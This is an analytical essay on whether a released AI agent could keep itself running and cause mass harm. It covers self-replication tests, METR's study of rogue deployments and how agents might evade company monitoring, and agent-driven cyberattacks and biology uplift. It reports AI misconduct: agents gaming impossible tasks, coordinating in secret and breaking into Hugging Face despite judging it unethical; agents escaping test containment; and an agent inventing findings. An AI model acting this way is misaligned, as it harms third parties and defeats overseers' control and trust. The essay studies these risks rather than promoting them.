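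A person who releases an agent deliberately can remove the first of those two obstacles by being the customer. The paper also concluded that replication might soon become possible, either through better models or with human assistance. The second obstacle is harder to remove in advance, because if the copies are fragile, somebody has to keep repairing them.

It is easy to read too much or too little into these scores. UK AISI explains that the tests measure component tasks and not the whole ability, so failure is more informative than success. A model that cannot do one of the necessary parts cannot do the whole, but a model that usually succeeds at each part may still often fail at the whole. If a model had an 80 per cent chance of success in each of the four areas, and the chances were independent, it would succeed in all four only about 41 per cent of the time (0.8^4). Allowing ten attempts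 is also generous, because an agent that fails an identity check nine times in the real world will probably have attracted some attention. However, the models in that study are now far out of date.

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers two years of its testing, includes "simplified self-replication" among three kinds of autonomy it tracks. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* describes self-replication as a particularly concerning area of improvement in that report. A simplified test that leaves out obstacles such as suspicious hosting companies and unpaid bills can show that a model has the technical skills to copy itself, but those skills may not determine whether a released agent could keep itself running and spread.

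### Rogue deployments inside AI companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined a more realistic setting, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using agents for their own work, including models the public had not seen. METR assessed whether those agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission, and how well it would withstand security and monitoring.

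The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, the models' unedited reasoning, and private information about how staff used and monitored them. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. It expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months.

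Wiblin (2026), in a video about the report, explains that a rogue deployment would probably fail because an agent must complete a long series of steps without a serious mistake to last for weeks. If somebody becomes suspicious, all its records, from bills to activity logs, have to be consistent with one another. The agents in METR's tests made obvious errors, and some of their attempts to avoid attention drew more of it. METR researcher David Rein spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a hostile model. Rein estimated that a real one taking enough actions to achieve anything would be caught within days, or weeks at most.

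Poor judgement seems to have been a bigger problem than lack of technical skill. Rein collected 16 strategies that would work against the company's monitoring and 16 that would not, and Anthropic's best internal models did little better than chance at telling them apart. The same models could complete nearly all of METR's software tasks, including some that take a professional 10 or 20 hours. Epoch AI and METR also found elsewhere that models are weaker at work that can't be checked. An agent in hiding has this problem because it rarely learns whether a move was good until it is too late to try another.

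METR's result applies only partly to an agent that someone releases on purpose. An agent inside an AI company has a lot of computing power within reach and inherits the permissions of the employee it works for, but it has to hide from the people who own the machines, who have strong reasons to look for it. An agent with a cooperative owner starts with much less computing power, but it is allowed to use it, so at first there is nothing to investigate. It also doesn't need to steal its weights, because anyone can download an open-weight model for free, whereas at Anthropic and OpenAI two people have to approve access to the weights. METR had to infer motive from how often models cheat on hard tasks, but a released agent gets its motive from its owner's instruction.

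The difference shrinks once the agent does something harmful, because there are then victims and investigators, and the agent has to survive the kind of search that METR thought would defeat the agents of early 2026. One unresolved objection from commenters, that the companies had too much influence over METR's reassuring assessment, is also worth considering.

METR itself acknowledges much of this. Participants could withdraw silently before the end and redact private information, and METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. One commenter on the report pointed out that the evaluator needs this relationship more than the companies do. Still, the four companies had no right to approve the text, and METR published a conclusion that none of them would have chosen.

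### Whether an agent could pay its own way

An agent without an owner needs to earn money to keep running, and the published results on this are poor. Wiblin describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 got $5,000, four days of internet access and an instruction to make as much money as possible. In four runs it earned nothing. Andon Labs put an AI in charge of a shop in San Francisco. The AI ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them as merchandise, and its scheduling mistakes closed the shop for three days.

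How much this matters becomes clearer with a simple model of a growing population of agents. Suppose each copy earns e dollars a month and costs c to run, a new copy costs f to set up, and hosts and authorities shut down a fraction d of the copies every month. If the copies spend their whole surplus on new copies, the population grows only when:

(e − c) / f > d

With a surplus of $100 a month and a set-up cost of $1,000, the population would grow by a tenth each month if no copies were removed, and it would shrink if defenders removed more than a tenth each month. Defenders could therefore stop the spread without finding every copy at once. If the agents earn nothing (e = 0), the left-hand side is negative and they die out even if defenders remove none. An agent using 100 million tokens a day at the GLM-5.2 price has to earn about $1,400 a month to break even.

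Four days is a short trial, and many honest businesses earn nothing in their first week. An agent that is bad at running a shop might still support itself through crime, which could pay better than honest work or let the agent steal computing power instead of paying for it. Supporting itself this way would require the same skills as attacking computer networks.

The model also understates the risk in one respect. It describes when a population grows, but an agent with a destructive goal may not need a population. A single copy with a few months of prepaid computing could be enough if it had a good way to cause harm, so defenders who removed 95 per cent of the copies might still miss one capable of causing a catastrophe.

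### Highly autonomous cyber-capable agents and "sovereign agents"

Two pieces of policy research from 2026 describe a self-supporting agent. The first, published in March, introduced the term "highly autonomous cyber-capable agents" for systems that could attack well-defended networks for weeks or months without continuous human oversight, at the level of a sophisticated criminal group or possibly an intelligence agency. Such an agent would need offensive skill and the ability to maintain its own infrastructure, coordinate its copies, acquire resources, avoid shutdown and adapt. No current system is known to do all of this.

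The researchers who coined the term arrived at 2028 to 2030 by extrapolating from the length of tasks that models could complete, which was then doubling every seven or eight months. They called this extrapolation naive. In November 2026, METR put the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months. If that pace also held for computer security tasks, the wait would be about half as long, and the date would move up to 2027 or 2028. The extrapolation still assumes that models that succeed on test tasks can also run a hidden operation, and METR's work inside the companies gives some reason to doubt that.

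They considered losing control of such agents a more speculative risk than states and criminals using them as tools, and thought it unlikely with early versions. An agent acting for itself would have to support itself and stick to its own objectives while many parties tried to tamper with it or shut it down. An agent that someone releases with a destructive goal faces the same obstacles once its owner stops helping it.

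The second piece, *Sovereign Agents: The Pathway to Irreversible Loss of Control*, came from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, around the end of October. It mainly distinguishes persistent agents from sovereign agents, according to *Guilty On Two Counts* (Hermes, 2026), a summary written by an AI for a personal blog. Both kinds run outside human control, but a persistent agent pursues a fixed goal with an end point, while a sovereign agent pursues its own survival indefinitely and its aims change over time.

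The CNAS researchers call an agent minimally sovereign if it can keep its own model and computing power available and revise its own goals. It has "expanded sovereignty" if it can also acquire resources, increase its numbers, coordinate with other agents, resist shutdown and improve itself. The researchers warn of "proliferation with no kill switch" and write that if such agents "are not already possible, they will be soon".

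An agent told to destroy humanity fits neither category well. It has a fixed goal, like a persistent agent, but the goal would take so long that it would need most of what a sovereign agent needs. Hyperdimensional's essay *on the loose* explains that any sufficiently capable agent with a long-term objective may have cause to protect its computing power, money and copies, because losing them would keep it from achieving the objective. The agent doesn't have to be conscious or value its own existence, and the person who releases it doesn't have to tell it to survive, though ChaosGPT's creator did, in its fifth goal.

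Of the capabilities on the CNAS list, only goal revision would hurt the attacker. An agent that rewrote its own goals to survive might well drop the goal of killing everyone, since people run the power stations and chip factories it depends on. An agent that kept that goal would first have to replace everything people do to keep it running, which is far beyond anything in the evidence, or else it would stop soon after succeeding. This problem doesn't arise at the lower threshold of harm, because a disaster that kills a few hundred people would not cut off the agent's electricity.

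### Amodei's warning and the replies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned in an essay that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet in as little as six to 12 months, a much shorter timescale than 2028. ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026) reports that he also called for the industry to slow down. He thought such a swarm, linked by malicious software, could cause billions of dollars in damage, and more if AI became more powerful without guardrails. His main example was the Hugging Face incident in July, in which OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and broke into another company's servers.

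Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of new technologies, also takes the possibility seriously. The worry is that an agent could end up on hardware its developer doesn't control, paid for by the agent itself or by people who don't know it is there. Then, Aguirre says, "there's no one to turn you off".

Others reject the idea that the summer's incidents show AI beginning to follow its own agenda. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told the Associated Press that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" and that the security of the test environments was extremely lax. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne who also sits on an OpenAI advisory council, called the Hugging Face break-in negligence, not the work of a super-capable AI going rogue. They may be right,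 but a released agent would follow its owner's agenda, and lax security would help it as much as it helped OpenAI's models.

ABC News reports that some AI experts find a takeover far-fetched because the internet is divided into many separately run networks with different owners and software, and a method that works against one may be useless against the next. But many of those owners depend on the same few suppliers. The same article describes how, in 2024, one faulty update from a security company grounded flights and disrupted banks, hospitals and government offices around the world.

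That example supports Amodei's warning about billions of dollars in damage better than his warning about a takeover. The 2024 failure was very disruptive, but it gave nobody control of the affected machines. To hold a large part of the internet, agents would have to stay on those machines while their owners repaired and replaced them, and in tests agents have done worst at persistence. Damage above $1 billion therefore seems much closer than an agent population that nobody can remove. Amodei's dates also refer to the most capable systems. If open-weight models remain four to seven months behind on computer security, a small actor would have to wait until the second half of 2027 at the earliest, and defenders would have that time to prepare.

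### Whether it has already happened

Nobody has publicly documented an AI agent that kept itself running in the wild without human support. The incidents of summer 2026 came closest. Hermes reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta each disclosed agents that had escaped containment during security tests and attacked real systems. But these agents were pursuing narrow, assigned tasks. According to Hyperdimensional, those in the Hugging Face incident were rogue but not self-sustaining, because they did not copy their weights or look for new computing power.

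Many agents run for long periods on private machines. By its own account, the agent behind the Hermes blog runs on a server in somebody's house, publishes every morning without a prompt, and survives restarts. The owner pays for the electricity and can turn the server off.

The absence of a known case is some evidence that no agent has sustained itself, but weaker evidence than it would be for a new kind of bomb, because a successful agent might escape notice. An agent that earned money, rented machines and multiplied would deal with many companies and people. The agents METR studied made mistakes that a competent person would have avoided, so the first agents to try this would probably be clumsy, and some would probably get caught.

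## What agents can damage through computer networks

An agent doesn't have to survive for long to do damage, and some kinds of damage require only a network connection. Criminals and at least one government have already used agents to break into organisations, so there are real cases to compare with the laboratory tests. Almost all of these attackers wanted data or money, so estimates of what an agent could do for someone who wanted destruction rely partly on inference.

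### Criminals and spies who used agents

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a single criminal had used Claude Code, its agent for programmers, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal threatened to publish the data and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. Claude Code did work that would normally take several people. It did much of the hacking, sorted the stolen files and helped set the ransoms. But the criminal stayed involved throughout, and Anthropic, which could see the activity on its own service, closed the accounts.

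Three months later, Anthropic described a more autonomous campaign and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group aimed Claude Code at about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation. The agent also made up findings, reporting passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as secret discoveries, so somebody had to check its results. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little for anyone else to verify the account. If the estimate is right, people did very little of the work, but a released agent would have to supply their judgement itself.

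The attackers in the 2026 cases had less skill or less backing. *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that an amateur breached 14 companies with the help of Claude and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The agents did the routine work, but the amateur left "a few gaping holes" in the operation. The agents apparently made up for the amateur's lack of skill at breaking in, but not for carelessness.

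In October, Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026) described a security researcher who spent a couple of weeks watching one Chinese-speaking hacker break into the websites of more than 100 companies. Deccan Chronicle's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Dollars* (2026) puts the cost of the campaign at about $5,000, or less than $50 per company. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) calls hackers of this kind "AI agent babysitters". They still supervise their agents rather than releasing them and leaving them alone, but one person can supervise a hundred break-ins.

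The most widespread misuse so far involves ARTEX, free software that turns a language model of the user's choice into a group of hacking agents. The user states an objective in ordinary language and has little to do after that. ARTEX's developer published it in July 2026 for authorised security testing. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), criminals and other hackers have used it since August against targets including banks, governments, hospitals and energy companies. Some intrusions took less than three hours from the choice of a target to privileged access.

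ARTEX can use closed models such as Claude and GPT, but Chinese models were the most common on the attackers' systems that investigators examined, above all DeepSeek's cheap Flash models. The attackers evidently didn't need the best model. The developer withdrew the software in October, but other people had already copied and adapted it, so it kept spreading. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet, a count that doesn't distinguish criminals from other users.

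ARTEX comes close to a released agent in its autonomy, but the damage so far has been modest. Attackers took personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. The FBI also wrote that a compromise of one backup provider "enabled access" to more than 2,250 of its customers' systems. Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), which carried the text six days later, makes the much weaker claim of "attempted sign-ins".

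An attack on the European Commission that same autumn was more disruptive. Martin (2026), in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*, reports that staff noticed the first signs on 22 October and that the attack reportedly disrupted personnel systems, including payroll and medical reimbursements, for more than ten days. The Commission itself took some services offline as a precaution. Investigators found no evidence of a data breach affecting staff broadly and knew of no ransom demand. The Commission confirmed that the attackers had used a publicly available AI tool, which Politico identified as ARTEX, but it did not say who they were or what they wanted.

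*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The NCSC blames ready-made hacking software together with cheap open models and illegal resellers of access to closed ones. It also says the attackers are exploiting no new kinds of weakness, the agents are noisy and therefore easy to detect, and ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. Earlier in November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws being found. Both reports can be true if attackers are switching to agents faster than they are finding additional victims.

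People can also blame AI for failures it did not cause. In mid-November, Americans experienced several days of outages at Microsoft, large banks and the Federal Aviation Administration, as the FBI issued its warning. Stanton (2026), in *What is ARTEX?*, found no evidence linking the outages to ARTEX, and several had ordinary technical causes.

### Tests on simulated networks

Real attackers choose easy victims, so controlled tests are better evidence of what an agent could do against harder ones. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes The Last Ones as a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a person about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in April 2026, but averaged 22 steps across its ten attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

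That network was an easy target because the model started with access to it, nobody was defending it, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but that the test could not show whether it would succeed against good defences.

A later version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI believes such skills increasingly emerge as a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. A developer may therefore make a model better at attacking networks without intending to. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier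 projections* adds that in February AISI estimated that the length of security tasks models can do doubles every 4.7 months, down from its earlier estimate of 8. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) responded by building harder networks. It worked on the hardest, Zero Energy, for five months with the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. Zero Energy follows many recommended security practices. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says that Zero Energy, unlike The Last Ones, has no deliberately planted way in. The two Astra models found routes that its builders had not intended in every run they completed.

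| Model | Simulated network | Attempts completed | Median time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | |
| Claude Mythos Preview (later version) | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None | |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours, $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours, $168 |

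*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI said the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour it had not seen on its networks before. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected Zero Energy to "hold for a lot longer".

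Twelve successes out of twelve is a small sample, but it rules out a low success rate on this network. A model that succeeded 78 per cent of the time would have about a 5 per cent chance of succeeding twelve times in a row (0.78^12). The larger uncertainty is about other networks. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) stresses that no security team was watching, that a setup error gave the model a head start, and that OpenAI had switched off the public version's safeguards. A customer therefore could not count on repeating the result with that version. An open-weight model with the same skills would not have these safeguards, and one could appear in the first half of 2027 if open-weight models continue to trail the leading models by as much as they do now.

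The absence of defenders matters more when an agent has to stay hidden for weeks while it searches for something valuable, which would be much harder on a watched network. An agent that only has to break things might need just a few hours, and even 15 hours is less than a weekend. A good security team would still notice many attacks in that time, but many organisations don't have one on duty at night.

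A second set of tests used real software and hardware, and the results were more mixed. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model succeeded on 63 per cent of easy challenges, 30 per cent of medium ones and 39 per cent of hard ones, compared with 14 to 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any "Elite" challenges, the top category. GPT-6 Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the labels are only a rough guide to what is difficult for an AI. Zero Energy may therefore overstate how reliably GPT-6 Astra would get into the best-protected real systems.

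OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability "Critical" if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets "given only a high level desired goal". The second condition comes close to describing a released agent. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra this rating when it launched the model in November, and AISI says its results support the rating for both Astra models.

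### The attack on Hugging Face

Hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the best account of the attack, written by two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who spent six days at OpenAI examining the records.

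On 8 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to exploit known software flaws. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and others on an unreleased prototype. OpenAI meant to isolate them from one another. Some tasks were accidentally impossible, and the agents given those tasks began looking for ways to cheat. While looking, they found signs of other agents and a way to leave them messages. One agent set up a message board that evening. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files.

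The agents soon worked out how to produce a passing answer to any task. They wrongly expected the scoring program to check how they had got the answer, and spent most of their effort trying to get past that check. Hundreds of agents worked on this together, with one handing out assignments and others passing them on. Some ran experiments for the others to learn from, even though this was likely to ruin their own scores.

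They turned to Hugging Face because they hoped to find clues there about the scoring program. On 11 July, one agent found a way to obtain data it should not have had, and hundreds of others joined within hours. About 700 agents took part in total and gained control of some of the company's servers. Of the 533 agents active on the board during this period, more than 90 per cent joined quickly. The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but treated helping the group as more important. The attack faded on 12 July, when many of the agents' runs ended for reasons the investigators could not explain.

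OpenAI did not notice at first that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, a customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data was affected. After an internal alarm on 19 July, OpenAI traced the break-in to its own agents, and it took responsibility on 21 July. It has not published the exact instructions it gave the agents.

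The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, and they admit the agents were often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. The main outline is probably sound, since OpenAI's own investigation agrees with it, but the smaller counts are approximate.

Critics who blame the episode on negligence have a good case. According to ABC News, Vishal Misra said that "no security engineer would ever let that system run" and that the agents talked to one another because training had rewarded them for it. OpenAI largely confirms this. It trains its agents to communicate, found that unintended communication had risen sharply during training, and admits that it could have acted on earlier signs.

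The negligence explains how the agents got out of the test and why nobody stopped them, but not how they then kept up an attack on another company for days. Their ability to do that matters more to someone who would release an agent deliberately. In most of that summer's incidents, including those at other AI companies, the models got in by basic methods, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). This suggests that some of the systems they entered were also poorly protected.

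The Hugging Face attack is limited evidence about misuse, partly because no outsider directed it. The prototype that led the attack was available only within OpenAI and ran without the safeguards that customers face, and OpenAI gave some agents far more computing for reasoning than it sells to the public. A small actor in July 2026 had no access to anything similar. The attack is still good evidence that agents this capable can coordinate in large numbers against a real target, and that they may go along with something they have themselves described as wrong.

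Money may be less of an obstacle than it seems. OpenAI has not said how much computing the 700 agents used, but if each used 100 million tokens, the same number of tokens from GLM-5.2 would have cost about $32,000 at its July price. Many individuals could afford that. However, GLM-5.2 was a much weaker model, and buying more tokens would not have made up for that.

### How much financial damage is possible

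Few single break-ins cause $1 billion in damage, the lower threshold for a catastrophe, but the worst computer failures often do. The Morris worm of 1988 is the oldest comparison and the only one known to have come from one person acting alone. Robert Morris, a graduate student, released the worm and lost control of it. The US General Accounting Office estimated the damage at $100,000 to $10 million. The internet was tiny then, and few businesses depended on it.

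That had changed a great deal by 2017, when Russian military intelligence attacked Ukraine with a destructive program called NotPetya. The program also spread to companies elsewhere, including the shipping line Maersk and the drug maker Merck. A White House assessment put the total damage at more than $10 billion, ten times the threshold. In 2024, the security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers with a faulty update, according to Microsoft. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the outage cost the largest American companies $5.4 billion.

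In each of these cases, many organisations failed together. Damage from break-ins at separate companies adds up much more slowly. The average data breach in IBM's 2025 survey cost about $4.4 million, so an attacker would need around 225 average victims to cause $1 billion in damage. The hacker who got into the websites of more than 100 companies probably caused only a small fraction of that, because a breached website usually costs far less than the breaches in IBM's survey.

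One large victim can be enough, however. When hackers halted production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover in 2025, the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that measures such events, estimated the cost to the British economy at £1.9 billion, or about $2.5 billion. A loose group of mostly young criminals claimed responsibility. If the claim is true, people without the backing of a state have already crossed the $1 billion line without a released agent. (Much of this sum was lost business, and a strict reading of California's law, which counts damage to property, might exclude it.)

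This level of harm is already possible without a released agent, but an agent would let less skilled people attempt it, and more often. Someone who only wants to cause damage also has an easier task than an extortionist, who has to negotiate, collect the money and hide it. AISI's tests involve breaking into a single network, so they don't show that an agent could repeat NotPetya. But by December 2026 the best closed models seem capable of most of the work in an attack on one large company, which makes $1 billion in damage the most plausible catastrophe an agent could cause through computer networks.

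### What it would take to kill people

Cyberattacks have killed very few people. The clearest evidence of deaths comes from hospitals, where an attack can delay tests and treatment. In 2025, a London hospital trust said that a long wait for a blood test result had contributed to a patient's death during a 2024 ransomware attack on a laboratory company. McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay estimated that ransomware attacks on hospitals killed between 42 and 67 patients on Medicare, the US insurance programme mainly for older people, from 2016 to 2021. Because those deaths are spread over many attacks, no single attack in the study is likely to have killed close to 50 people.

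Power failures can kill more people. The blackout of August 2003 left about 50 million people in the United States and Canada without power, and a study by Anderson and Bell found about 90 additional deaths in New York City. In February 2021, Texas lost much of its power for days in freezing weather, and the state counted 246 deaths from the storm and its effects. Neither blackout resulted from a cyberattack, though a software fault contributed to the first. They show that a regional blackout can pass the lower threshold for deaths if it lasts long enough or comes at a bad time.

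To kill many people, an AI agent would have to reach systems that lives depend on and cause a failure that outlasts emergency generators, manual operation and repairs. The failure would also have to affect a large population at once, since neighbouring hospitals and power companies can usually help when the trouble is local. In December 2015, Russian hackers cut electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, but staff restored it within about six hours, partly by operating equipment by hand. The attackers had state backing and months to prepare, but no deaths were reported.

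Tests provide little evidence about whether an agent could do this. AISI's Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system, which runs machinery. Mythos Preview failed it in April, though it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part and never really attempted the industrial part. The later version of the model completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. This suggests that an agent can reach industrial controls in a simulation, but it doesn't show that the agent could keep real machinery out of action while engineers worked to restore it. NCSC's *Cyber chief* warns that Britain faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. Such attacks could be very costly without killing anyone.

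An agent could therefore cross the 50-death threshold through a computer network, but it would probably need luck as well as skill, such as a blackout that happens to fall during a heatwave. Killing millions of people would require essential services to fail across whole countries for weeks or months, even as governments put every available person to work on restoring them. No computer failure has come close to causing disruption on that scale.

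If a cyberattack killed millions, it would more likely do so by starting a war. The researchers who described highly autonomous cyber-capable agents warn that an attack could accidentally affect the systems that control nuclear weapons and leave governments little time to work out what had happened. They expect fear of escalation to restrain states, but it would not restrain someone who wanted mass death. The agent could not cause a nuclear war alone, because leaders would have to misread the attack and choose to respond with nuclear weapons.

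## Whether an agent could help cause mass deaths by biological or chemical means

Computer failures rarely kill many people, and engineers can usually repair the damage. A contagious disease kills directly and spreads between people, so a single release could do harm out of proportion to the effort behind it. This is why most accounts of how a small actor might kill millions involve biology. Chemical weapons don't spread this way, so although a chemical attack could pass the lower threshold of harm, as Aum Shinrikyo's did in Tokyo, it is hard to see how one could cause a global catastrophe.

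Nearly all the research is about a person who asks a language model for advice. We can learn less from it about a released agent, which would need someone else to do the physical work.

### Knowledge and hands-on skill

Biologists can write down much of what they know, but they learn some of it, called tacit knowledge, only by doing the work. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, divide it into expert judgement that rarely gets written down, physical skill that is hard to describe, and know-how spread across a team. They estimate that a beginner can learn to handle basic equipment in days with a supervisor or weeks without one, but that learning to diagnose undocumented failures takes years.

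An agent can search the literature, analyse data, run specialised software and write messages, but people, or machines that people own and stock, have to do the physical work. The agent would depend on helpers, laboratories and suppliers, any of whom could refuse, ask questions or call the police. Some suppliers screen DNA orders, for example. Trained helpers might recognise what they were making, and untrained ones would make beginners' mistakes.

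Automation reduces this dependence somewhat. In an early round of *ABC-Bench*, a set of biological tasks for AI agents, code written by a model ran a laboratory robot successfully in three separate experiments. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes other systems in which a language model planned and carried out physical experiments. But somebody still has to own such a robot, stock it and let the agent use it.

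### Whether practical skill is the bottleneck

Those who think practical skill is the main obstacle can point to Aum's biological programme, which failed even though it had ample money and trained staff and much of the relevant science was already public. They argue that if attackers had lacked only information, more of them would have succeeded, so attackers must have lacked practical skill, which a chatbot can't convey in text.

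This argument is weaker than it looks, because very few groups have tried, and we can't tell from a handful of failures whether the cause was a lack of skill or something else, such as Aum's carelessness. A model can also do more than a library, because it can answer questions about what went wrong. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But the test used written questions, and a beginner may not notice a detail that an expert would have included in the question.

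Jia and her colleagues at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio think the obstacle is real but low. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related subjects in 2022, and thousands of students, some still at school, enter an international competition in engineering biological systems each year. The rarer forms of judgement take much longer to learn, but Jia and her colleagues argue that the simplest kinds of misuse would not require them. Many people can learn the basics, but most of those who did had teachers, equipment and a legitimate reason to be in a laboratory. An attacker working in secret might have none of these.

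*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), a paper from the research organisation RAND, makes the strongest claim, that AI models of the kind available in 2024 can already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon. Brent and McKelvey questioned three models from that year about a biological test case and judged the guidance accurate. They also point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out difficult chemical syntheses and built a bomb.

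The Norwegian case is good evidence that a determined loner can teach himself hard practical work. It is weaker evidence about biology, where the materials are alive and failures are harder to interpret. The dialogues show that the models could give good instructions, but not whether a beginner could follow them or would have done worse with a search engine.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

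*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a direct test of this, which the research group Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. The group recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use only the internet. Each person worked alone in an equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on five tasks that stood in for the work of producing a virus. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests, and the staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

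On the main measure, finishing the three core tasks, four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The difference is not statistically significant, and it is far from the large advantage that the models' test scores might have suggested.

The more detailed results slightly favoured AI. AI users had higher success rates on four of the five tasks and on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have made success somewhat less likely or more than twice as likely.

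The trial could easily have missed a real effect because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. With the rates they saw, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result makes a very large benefit from mid-2025 models unlikely but does not rule out a moderate one.

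The participants also faced fewer obstacles than a real attacker would. They didn't have to buy materials, set up a laboratory or hide what they were doing. They practised the steps as separate exercises rather than as one project, and some of the exercises were easier than the real work. However, a determined attacker might persist for longer than eight weeks.

Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits the idea that people learn manual work best by watching it. People who used the models more did no better on the one task where the researchers could check. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may not know what to ask or how to recognise a wrong answer.

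Wrong answers were a large part of the problem. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the records of one task that began with a planning step on a computer. The original analysis had implied that 56 of the AI users got this step right and that only 12 of them, or 21 per cent, then succeeded in the lab. Rodriguez and her colleagues checked the participants' notebooks and found that only 29 had attempted something that could have worked, which makes the success rate 12 out of 29, or 41 per cent.

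Many of the failures that seemed to come from poor manual skill therefore began with a bad plan, often on a model's advice. The 41 per cent figure may overstate the participants' manual skill, since people who planned well may also have been more careful at the bench. But Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and respond better to badly written questions. The same trial would probably show a larger benefit today, but nobody knows how much larger.

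### Tasks that need only a computer

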